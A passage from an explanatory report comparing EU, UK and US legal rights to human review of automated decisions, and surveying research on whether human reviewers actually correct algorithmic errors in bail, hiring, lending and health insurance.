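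The court held that CK was entitled to know the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to CK's data, in a form an ordinary person can understand. Handing over a complicated formula isn't enough, but it may be enough to show how much different data would have changed the result. If the company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. National law can't put trade secrecy first in every case.

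An explanation of this kind, which CK has to request, helps most with recourse but can also expose an error. For example, CK would discover a mistake if the company said that two fewer missed payments would have led to approval and CK had never missed one.

### Changes to Article 22 that aren't law yet

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify several EU laws. It would change Article 22 from a ban into a list of cases where companies may automate decisions. It would also let them treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

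The member states have been more cautious. The compromise text described in the Council of the EU's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), keeps the ban and its limited exceptions and deals with contracts in a recital, an introductory passage that guides interpretation. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights group EDRi, had welcomed an earlier draft that also appeared to drop the Commission's restructuring. But the recital in the Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), still says that a company may automate a contract decision that a person could have made. It adds that if several automated methods are equally effective, the company should choose the least intrusive one.

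This would matter to passive users. Under the existing guidelines, automation isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would work. An employer with tens of thousands of applications might be able to justify automatic sifting, but a small lender with enough loan officers might not. Under the recital, having those loan officers would no longer weaken the lender's case for automation. Its customers would keep the right to ask for human intervention, but they would lose a protection that applied even if they didn't ask.

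None of this was in force in early December 2026. The member states agreed their position on October 21, but talks can start only once the European Parliament has agreed its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act instead regulates systems that it classes as high-risk. These include many that companies and governments use for hiring, lending, public benefits, and life and health insurance.

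Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the right training and authority. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover.

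This ensures that somebody could override a bad decision, but it does not require anyone to examine any particular decision. An employer could give a trained recruiter a working override button that the recruiter might never have a reason to press.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a narrower right than Article 22(3) of the GDPR. If a decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly significant effects, a person who considers that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right isn't limited to solely automated decisions, so a person can still ask for an explanation when a bank employee was involved. But Article 86 doesn't entitle them to a review or a new decision, and the act leaves it to national law to set penalties for ignoring a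 request.

EU lawmakers have postponed much of this. The change took effect on July 27, 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2, 2027 as the new start date for the main duties for the systems described here, including Article 14.

Article 86 is in a different chapter, whose original start date was August 2, 2026, so on a literal reading it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Someone who asked for an explanation today could expect a dispute over whether the right exists yet.

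### Removed posts and locked accounts

The Digital Services Act avoids the problem with "solely" by covering both human and automated decisions. When an online platform removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account, it must give the user reasons and say whether it used automation. Under Article 20, the user then has six months to complain free of charge. The platform must reverse the decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. It can't decide complaints by software alone, and qualified staff must supervise the process. Small companies are generally exempt.

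Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets a user take a dispute with a platform to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide. This costs the user little or nothing. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses, but it doesn't have to follow the ruling. Regulators can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the act, but not just for making a wrong decision about a post.

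The Platform Work Directive will give stronger rights to people who find work through apps. If software makes or even supports a decision, the worker can ask for an explanation and a review, and the company must reply in writing within two weeks. For serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing to pay, the company must also give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, even if the worker hasn't asked for them. The company's reviewers must have the training and authority to override the software, and the company can't punish them for doing so.

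If the decision violated the worker's rights, the company must correct it or pay compensation. It must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, which may mean changing the software or no longer using it. One worker's complaint could therefore help others who never complained.

The directive also requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account, whether or not the worker complains. Under this rule, a person would have had to decide before Gregory Hardin, the Chicago driver who says Uber flagged his account after he bought a new phone, lost his work. It is less clear how carefully that person must look at the case.

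EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many seemed unlikely to meet that deadline. Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, described progress in August as slow and expected the main Czech provisions to start on January 1, 2027. Germany was still drafting its law in May, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). Until a country passes its law, drivers there have to rely on the GDPR, because a directive doesn't by itself bind private companies.

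### Britain drops the ban

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. Since February 2026, companies have generally been allowed to make significant decisions by software alone, for any purpose that data protection law otherwise allows. The old restrictions largely still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

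The company must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. A British lender no longer has to show that automation is necessary for a contract, so for most of its customers, a person now gets involved only if the customer asks. The EU recital would create the same position.

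The act does improve on the word "solely" by counting a decision as automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging this has to consider how far profiling produced the decision. The involvement of the clerk who clicks after three seconds would almost certainly not count as meaningful. Ministers can make rules on what counts, which could clarify or weaken the test. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but don't have to follow it.

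### California and Colorado

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, so states have written their own rules.

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decision technology that businesses already using it must follow by January 1, 2027. The rules cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, work and health care, but only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. For human involvement to count, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A business therefore can't avoid the rules by having someone approve outputs without reviewing them, but decisions with real human involvement fall outside the rules, as they do under Article 22.

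California also requires businesses to tell people before the decision that they use the technology and, in general, to let people opt out. A business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result. Businesses have an incentive to choose the appeal, because each person who opts out needs staff time straight away, whereas most people who receive a bad decision won't appeal. People can also ask how the technology reached its result. Fines can reach roughly $2,700 for each violation, or about $8,000 for an intentional one.

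Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and government benefits. Its test is much wider than Article 22's or California's, because the software only has to be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. A bank that buys a credit score would still be covered if a conscientious loan officer also reviewed the application.

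Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the organisation must explain in plain language what it decided, what part the software played and what rights the person has. The person can then ask for human review. Under Colorado's unusually detailed definition of that review, the reviewer must have the power to change the decision, be trained for the job, consider the primary evidence, know the main factors behind the output, and not "default to the system output". The Cigna doctors who signed denials in batches without opening files would not have met this definition.

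The law has large exceptions, however. The organisation must offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so a company could easily argue for refusing a review that costs $60 when the dispute is about $40. People can demand corrections to false data, such as a wrong address, but not to "opinions, predictions, scores". The law also excludes content moderation and much fraud prevention, which might exempt a system like Michigan's MiDAS.

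A higher price counts as adverse only if it is likely to limit someone's access to the service or fundamentally change it. A driver who overpays $40 to renew her car insurance probably gets no notice or review, even though she may be the kind of customer who never checks the price.

Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). Individuals can't sue under it, and companies get a chance to fix a violation first (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*).

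Colorado's law is due to start on January 1, 2027. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) says this depends on the attorney general finishing the detailed rules by then. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the law.

### A doctor has to decide

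Several states have passed health insurance laws that apply before an insurer denies care. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to decide whether care is medically necessary. Software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The professional must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

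Small differences in the wording of these laws matter a lot. Texas bans insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly". Nebraska bans only denials for which an algorithm is the "sole basis", so a doctor could still simply confirm what the algorithm recommends. Arizona's law, which took effect in mid-2026, requires the insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent judgement. Insurance regulators enforce these laws, and the penalties vary by state.

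These laws help patients who would never appeal, but they cover fewer denials than they seem to. They apply to judgements about medical necessity, which account for few of the denials on HealthCare.gov. They generally don't cover denials for missing paperwork or excluded services. Federal law also keeps states from applying them to Medicare Advantage plans or to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most American workers with insurance through their job. Medicare has its own rule that a health professional must review denials made on medical grounds.

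### The rights compared

| Right | Decisions covered | Who starts it | What the reviewer must be able to do | What the person learns | Cost to the organisation | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, with serious effects | Nobody for the ban; the person for a review | Change the decision | That software decides, and how | Up to €20 million or 4% of turnover, plus compensation, for a breach | In force; changes proposed |
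| AI Act, Article 14 | Made with high-risk systems | No review of single decisions | Ignore, reverse or stop the system | Nothing under this article | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Starts December 2027 for most uses described here |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on a high-risk system's output | The person | No review | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Set by national law | Doubtful before December 2027 |
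| Digital Services Act, Articles 20 and 21 | Restrictions on posts and accounts | The user | Reverse the decision; the outside body can't force the platform to | Reasons, and whether software was used | Dispute costs; up to 6% of turnover for a breach | In force |
| Platform Work Directive | Made or supported by software | Nobody for the human decision on accounts; the worker for a review | Override the software | Written reasons for serious decisions | Correction or compensation, plus fines | Deadline passed; depends on national law |
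| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | No meaningful human involvement | The person | Intervene and reconsider | Information about the decision | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover for a breach | In force |
| California automated decision rules | Software replaces or substantially replaces a person | The person, by opting out or appealing | Analyse the case and overturn the result | Notice in advance; the logic on request | About $2,700 to $8,000 per violation | Businesses must comply by January 1, 2027 |
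| Colorado SB 26-189 | Software is more than a trivial factor | The person | Weigh the evidence and override | Plain explanation within 30 days | Up to $20,000 per violation | Due to start January 1, 2027 |
| State clinician laws | Insurance denials on medical necessity | Nobody | Decide on the patient's own facts (wording varies) | The ordinary denial notice | State penalties | In force in several states |

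### Who has to act first

Under all these laws, a person who wants an organisation to reconsider a finished decision has to ask. Better notices and stricter definitions of review help the people who ask. Even in Medicare Advantage, where the second review is automatic, someone must first file an appeal.

Some rules protect people even if they don't ask for a review, because the rules apply to the original decision. These are the ban in Article 22 where no exception applies, the requirement that a human decide whether to lock a platform worker's account, and the state laws that make a clinician responsible for a denial. A patient can benefit from such a law without knowing it exists.

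A patient can't easily tell when someone breaks a rule that requires a doctor to review denials. A denial that a doctor considered for ten minutes can look the same as one that a doctor signed unread. The public learned how Cigna's doctors signed denials because former employees talked to reporters. Without such a leak, a regulator would have to ask for records of, for example, how long each file was open and how often the doctor disagreed with the software.

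## Does a human reviewer correct the machine?

Records like these would show whether a doctor opened a patient's file, but not whether doing so improved the decision. The timing of a review matters too. A loan officer might check every rejection before the letters go out, or review one rejection again because the applicant has objected. Most experiments test checks made before a decision takes effect, which the AI Act's oversight duty also concerns. Their evidence applies only partly to most override rights, which promise a review after a complaint.

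### When a second look helps

A reviewer can correct the software's mistakes, but she can also spoil decisions that were right. Let e be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, d the share of those errors that she corrects, and f the share of correct decisions that she wrongly changes. After her review, the share of wrong decisions is:

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The more accurate the software is, the harder it is for a human reviewer to improve on it. Suppose the software is wrong with probability e, and the reviewer changes a wrong decision with probability d and a right one with probability f. Her review reduces errors only if d/f is greater than (1 − e)/e. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, she must be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one. If it is wrong half the time, she only has to be more likely to change a wrong decision than a right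 one.

The formula also shows why the rate at which reviewers agree with the software is a poor measure of their work. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* is a 2025 paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. It cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. Suppose a reviewer also agrees with the software 95% of the time, changing 50 of 1,000 decisions, and that 50 of the 1,000 were wrong. If she changes exactly the wrong ones, no errors remain, but if she picks at random, she corrects two or three, makes about 47 correct decisions wrong, and nearly doubles the number of errors.

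### Students, recruiters and officials

Dietvorst and colleagues found that people are keener to use an algorithm they can correct, but their corrections can make the results slightly worse. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, mostly students at a technical university in Zurich, to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as family background and favourite subject. They chose to get a prediction from either a statistical model or another person, knowing that both were typically off by 15 to 20 percentiles. One group had to submit the prediction unchanged, while the other could adjust it.

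Participants who couldn't change the model's predictions chose the model 66% of the time, and being able to change them raised that by 7 percentage points. Participants who could make changes also felt more confident in their answers, but their answers were off by an average of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for those who couldn't.

The participants changed 63% of the predictions, but they were bad at choosing which ones to change. They adjusted 60% of the worst predictions, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, and 64% of the rest. They also made smaller adjustments to the worst predictions than to the rest.

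The loss of 0.6 percentiles is tiny, so the experiment is better evidence that review without new information is useless than that it does much harm. The participants had only the facts that the model had already used, so they could not distinguish a student who did far better than her profile suggested from one who did as expected. They also never found out how accurate they had been.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each professional looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals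 earned more if they chose well.

Some professionals decided alone. Others got advice from either a "generic" AI, which strongly favoured men and mildly favoured Germans, or a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues told those who got advice which AI it came from, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both kinds of AI equally, but not very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI.

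The advice still affected whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians. A weak influence can have this effect if it pushes many choices in the same direction. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals as averse to algorithms rather than too trusting, so even people who often ignore software can evidently pass on its bias.

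They also report that the generic AI had more influence when its preferences matched the professional's own. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this selective adherence, and tested for it in the Netherlands in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). In one experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that fitted a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. But the pattern did not reappear in a test of 1,345 civil servants. That test came shortly after a scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, officials can learn to resist biased recommendations.

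### Judges who override a risk score

Experiments with invented stakes may understate how careful people are at work. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 real cases handled by 62 bail judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. In each case, the judge saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain the defendant before trial. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

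By law, these judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, so their decisions can be measured by how often the defendants they release do either. But a strict judge who releases only the safest defendants will look better on this measure than a lenient one. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them (17.5%) miss court or are arrested. If releasing the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have led to only 12 such cases (15%), her choices raised the rate by 2.5 percentage points.

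Another selection problem is that nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, so the behavior of defendants whose judges released nearly everyone gives a good idea of how those detained by other judges would have behaved.

On average, the judges' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's would have been. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

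The strong and weak judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the stronger judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to have worked in law enforcement.

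The weaker judges also overreacted to shocking cases. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, reports that they became less likely to release unrelated defendants after hearing about a defendant arrested for a serious violent felony while on pretrial release. Their release rate fell by up to about 12 percentage points over the next few work periods, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed.

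Judges in this city were professionals with full authority to override the software, but they usually decided from a written report before the hearing. Hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and judges typically asked defendants no questions and heard almost nothing from them.

Businesses can measure success more simply, by profit. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a car-parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. The merchants' overrides cut profitability by 5.77% overall. They did worse than the tool on mature and declining products but better on products whose sales were still growing, perhaps because the tool had less sales history to use for those.

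The software in all these studies was simple by current standards. Apart from the retailer's tool, the systems were a statistical model, a set of decision trees and a points score. With more accurate software, a reviewer has fewer mistakes to correct and more right decisions that she could wrongly change. If the software were wrong 1% of the time, she would have to be 99 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one just to correct as many mistakes as she introduced.

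### Who takes the blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and concludes that they rely on people to provide oversight that the evidence suggests they can't provide. Green argues that these policies can make matters worse, because governments can use the reviewer to justify a flawed system that they should never have adopted, and to escape responsibility when it causes harm.

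Suppose a city buys software that wrongly rejects 20% of valid benefit claims. Officials would struggle to defend it without a human reviewer, so they hire one. She catches a tenth of the mistakes, which means 18% of valid claims are still rejected. The city can now tell the public that a person checks every rejection. If a family loses its home over a wrongful rejection, an inquiry could blame the reviewer because her name is on the form.

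The EDPS shares many of these worries. It cites Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator can protect a technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. It also warns that organisations may test their software less thoroughly because they expect a person to catch problems, and argues that governments should ban unlawful systems rather than add a reviewer to them.

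This is the most serious objection to relying on human review, and it applies even when reviewers correct some mistakes. The city's reviewer helps a few people, but if her presence keeps a bad system running for another five years, many more people lose out. But Green's argument is weaker where the software already makes better decisions than the people it replaced, because abandoning it would lead to more wrong decisions.

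### Reviewers who know something the software doesn't

The best evidence against Green's argument comes from child protection. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines how staff at a child maltreatment hotline used a tool that scored the risk in each case. A technical fault sometimes caused the tool to show the wrong score. The staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

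This is strong evidence because the errors were real and the staff didn't know that researchers would later compare the faulty scores with the correct ones. Unlike Sele and Chugunova's students, the staff also knew what the caller had said, so they had reason to doubt a low score if the call described a child in danger.

The best bail judges and the car-parts merchants both suggest that people can correct a machine when they have relevant information it lacks. For example, a judge who knows that a defendant's arrests all stem from an addiction can order treatment instead of detention, but the score is based only on the number of arrests.

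These cases show that Green's pessimism about reviewers is too sweeping. But requiring reviews may not be enough to make them good, since only about six of the 62 judges did better than the algorithm. It would also be hard for a city to keep only the strong judges, because Angelova and colleagues could estimate their share, but their figures for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify them reliably. Training all the judges to focus on the factors that the stronger ones use may be more practical.

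### What a reviewer needs

Drawing on earlier research, the EDPS says a reviewer needs four things for effective oversight: a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the decision, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the job, such as wanting a fair result. Other evidence suggests that reviewers also need time and feedback on how their decisions turned out.

Research cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* suggests that people rely on software too much when a task is complex and they are in a hurry. How long a review should take depends on the question. A reviewer can confirm in seconds that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to judge whether the driver was breaking the law.

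**Independent information.** The software's own explanation is a poor substitute for outside evidence. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for fictional patients. Their choices were less accurate when the software recommended the wrong treatment and gave a simple, limited explanation. This could be a bigger problem now that AI systems can write a fluent justification for almost any decision.

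The timing of the machine's advice also matters. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge defendants and gave them AI advice either before or after they made their own judgement. Wrong advice harmed their judgements more when it came first. The EDPS accordingly suggests that reviewers could record their own view before they see the software's. But the reviewer then has to decide the whole case herself, which removes much of the saving from automation.

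Expertise alone doesn't solve this problem. In another study that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience.

A reviewer may have the formal power to change a decision but not know when to use it. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Without that guidance, reviewers can defend their decisions most easily by following the software.

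**Incentives.** Those professionals also said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. Only 13 of them, all volunteers, took part in this stage of the research, but few people would expect a junior employee to do otherwise. If wrong denials save an insurer money, even a reviewer with plenty of time and information may not want to find them.

Bail judges can learn that someone they released was arrested again, but never that someone they detained would have stayed out of trouble. Similarly, an insurer's doctor is unlikely to learn that a denial was wrong unless the patient appeals. If hardly any patients do, she may repeat the same mistake for years and believe that her work is excellent. People who don't appeal therefore make review worse for everyone, though this is not their fault.

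An organisation can create feedback without waiting for complaints. Airport security software sometimes adds an image of a fictional weapon to an X-ray of a bag, then immediately tells the screener whether she caught it or missed it. An insurer could similarly mix 20 denials it knows to be wrong into a doctor's ordinary caseload. If she reverses only three, the insurer can directly estimate d, the share of errors she corrects, and how much her review is worth. The insurer would also need to include some denials it knows to be right, because otherwise a doctor who reversed everything would get a perfect score.

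### How an employer can make review nominal

An employer can meet a rule that requires human review and still leave the reviewer too little time to correct the software's mistakes. Suppose she must finish 200 cases in an eight-hour day. Confirming the software's decision takes two minutes, but overriding it takes 12 because she has to write a justification. Confirming all 200 would take 400 of her 480 minutes. Each override adds 10 minutes, so she has time for at most eight. If 20 of the decisions are wrong, she has to let at least 12 of them stand, even if she spots every error.

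Nobody has told the reviewer to agree with the software, and the justification form may have a good purpose, such as preventing careless overrides. But extra effort discourages corrections, as it did in the annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe. A fairer rule would require the same written reasons whether she agrees with the software or overrides it, and set a quota that gives her time to write them.

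Penalties can have the same effect as quotas. Suppose a reviewer loses ten points in her performance assessment if she overrides a decision that turns out to be right, but only one point if she confirms a decision that turns out to be wrong. To protect her score, she should override only when she is at least 91% sure that the software is wrong, so she would confirm a decision even if she were 80% sure it was wrong.

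Some evidence suggests that reviewers respond to this kind of pressure. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who got algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40%. This is consistent with judges worrying less about being blamed for a mistake when they can point to the algorithm. The effect helped defendants here, but a recommendation to deny a claim could protect an insurer's doctor from blame in the same way.

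Public agencies have weakened reviews in more direct ways. Between 2014 and 2019, job centres in Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which received different amounts of help. Advisers could change the result, but according to the EDPS they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to change it. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. In Australia, many employees processed Robodebt notices without a proper review, partly because their targets were based on the number of notices processed rather than on accuracy.

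Reports of Cigna's batch denials and naviHealth's length-of-stay targets describe similar conditions in American insurance. A doctor at either company could have had every qualification the law requires.

Warning reviewers about automation bias won't fix any of this. The AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to help reviewers stay aware of the bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object that it also has motivational and organisational causes, which the reviewer's employer controls, not the software's maker. They add that the bias would be hard to prove in a particular case, because often nobody knows what the unbiased decision would have been. A regulator can much more easily check the hours, quotas and penalties that an employer sets.

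### When the affected person starts the review

Review after a complaint could work better than these experiments suggest, because contested decisions may contain a much larger share of errors than decisions in general. If 5% of an insurer's denials are wrong, a reviewer who checks all of them must be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one to correct more errors than they introduce. If 40% of contested denials are wrong, a reviewer who checks only those must be more than 1.5 times as likely. A reviewer who would add errors overall by checking every denial could therefore remove many by checking only the contested ones.

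The person who complains can also supply information that Sele and Chugunova's participants lacked. A patient can send in a missing test result, and a driver can explain that the new phone on his account is his own. The complaint shows the reviewer where to look, so she doesn't have to notice the problem herself. She may also take more care if she has to answer to the person who complained, since research cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that accountability to others reduces automation bias.

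There are also reasons to doubt that a reviewer will correct the machine. The reviewer of a complaint usually sees the original decision before she forms her own view, and this order did more harm in experiments by Agudo and colleagues. A colleague may have signed that decision. The reviewer may also think that most people who complain have no good case, and her employer may lose money each time she upholds a complaint.

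Medicare Advantage insurers reverse most appealed denials, so their reviewers are willing to depart from the first decision. But a high reversal rate doesn't show that reviewers correct the software's mistakes. Where new paperwork explains a reversal, the software might have reached the same result with that paperwork. The rate also doesn't show whether the reviewers were right to uphold the remaining denials.

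Asking the people affected can't show whether reviewers correct the machine either. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, interviewed 21 people who rent out holiday homes, then showed 223 survey participants a scenario in which a city looks for illegal rentals. Participants rated the decision-maker's ability and goodwill higher when a person worked with the software than when the software decided alone. But they were judging a description and couldn't know whether the person in it corrected any mistakes. If people think just as highly of a reviewer who approves every decision, the reviewer's presence could make them less likely to challenge a wrong one.

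A better test would use real complaints for which a panel of independent experts had already worked out the right answer. Researchers could hide the original decision from half of the reviewers, and withhold the complainant's new evidence from half of each group. Comparing the four groups would show how much of an appeal's success comes from the reviewer's judgement and how much from the evidence the complainant had to find and send in.

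## What protects people who never object?

Careful review of appeals doesn't help a patient who never appeals her insurer's denial. She can benefit if somebody checks the denial without waiting for her to ask, or if wrong denials cost the insurer enough that it issues fewer of them. The main remedies differ in how much she has to do.

| Remedy | What the person has to do | What it can do for someone who stays silent |
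|---|---|---|
| Automatic review after a failed appeal | File the first appeal | Make the insurer more careful |
| Automatic review of every denial | Nothing | Correct her denial |
| Random audit | Nothing | Correct her denial if it is in the sample, and make the insurer more careful |
| Larger penalties | Nothing, if other people appeal | Make the insurer more careful |
| Automatic repayment | Nothing | Return her money |
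| Collective lawsuit | Often nothing, once somebody sues | Return some of her money |
| Published appeal figures | Nothing | Help regulators find bad practices |
| AI that writes complaints | Notice the problem and ask for a letter | Very little |

### Automatic review after a failed appeal

Medicare Advantage already escalates some denials automatically. When a plan upholds a denial on appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer without a further request. CMS's *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)*, a guide from the agency that runs Medicare, lists the reviewer's deadlines as 72 hours for urgent cases, 30 days for most other requests for care and 60 days for payment disputes. Medicaid managed care, in which states pay private plans to cover people on Medicaid, has no such rule, and neither does the federal marketplace.

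Insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage in 2025, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the marketplace, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The gap between Medicare Advantage and Medicaid was wider in 2019, when Medicare Advantage plans reversed 82% and Medicaid plans 36%. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans* (2023) suggests that plans check appealed denials more carefully when they know an outside reviewer will see the file next. The independent reviewer overturned only 9% of the denials it received, as we would expect if plans had already reversed their weakest denials.

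If automatic review does much good, it does so by changing how plans behave, because the reviewer overturns very few denials. For every 1,000 Medicare Advantage denials in 2019, patients and doctors appealed 75. Plans reversed about 61 of those and sent about 14 to the reviewer, who overturned one.

The three markets differ in too many other ways for a comparison to test this reliably. Medicare members are older and need different care, and reversal rates vary widely by type of care, as the figures for nursing facilities and rehabilitation showed. Medicare Advantage plans also have other reasons to be careful about denials. The government audits a sample of their denials every year, and the Commonwealth Fund notes that their public quality ratings depend partly on how often the independent reviewer upholds their decisions.

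Some companies don't fit the pattern of higher reversal rates where review is automatic. UnitedHealth reversed 81% of appealed denials in Medicaid managed care, where no automatic review follows, while Kaiser reversed 40% in Medicare Advantage, where one does. Centene fits better, having reversed over 90% in Medicare Advantage and 54% in the marketplace.

KFF's 2025 figures cover only large insurers and non-urgent requests, while the 80.7% reversal rate for 2024 covered Medicare Advantage insurers generally. The lower figure for 2025 therefore doesn't show that patients are losing appeals more often.

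Even a real effect on reversal rates might not help people who never appeal. A plan can reverse every denial that is appealed without changing how it makes its initial decisions, which costs it little when few people appeal. If automatic review made plans careful in those initial decisions, fewer appealed denials would be wrong, and the reversal rate might well fall.

Automatic review helps people who appeal once and then give up. In 2019, 14 of the 37 states the inspector general studied offered Medicaid patients an outside medical review of a denial upheld on appeal, but only if they asked for it. Patients asked for a review of 5% of upheld denials, although reviewers overturned 46% of the denials they examined. Even fewer people asked for a state hearing, which can involve gathering evidence, presenting a case and waiting up to 90 days.

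Medicaid patients and their doctors appealed about 110 of every 1,000 denials, and plans upheld about 70 of those 110 denials. The number of cases an outside reviewer would see depends heavily on when the review starts.

| When an outside reviewer sees the case | Cases reviewed per 1,000 denials | Cases that nobody had appealed |
|---|---|---|
| If the patient asks after losing an appeal | 3 or 4 | 0 |
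| Automatically after a lost appeal | About 70 | 0 |
| Automatically after every denial the plan doesn't reverse | Up to 960 | Up to 890 |

The Medicare rule also has a gap. If a plan dismisses an appeal without deciding it, for example because it arrived late, the file doesn't go to the reviewer automatically. The patient has to ask for a review in writing within 65 days.

### Reviewing every denial

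California considered closing the larger gap for mental health care. Senate Bill 294 would have made insurers treat each denial as if the patient had appealed it, and send any denial they upheld to the state's independent reviewers within 24 hours. The bill would have covered patients up to age 26, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*.

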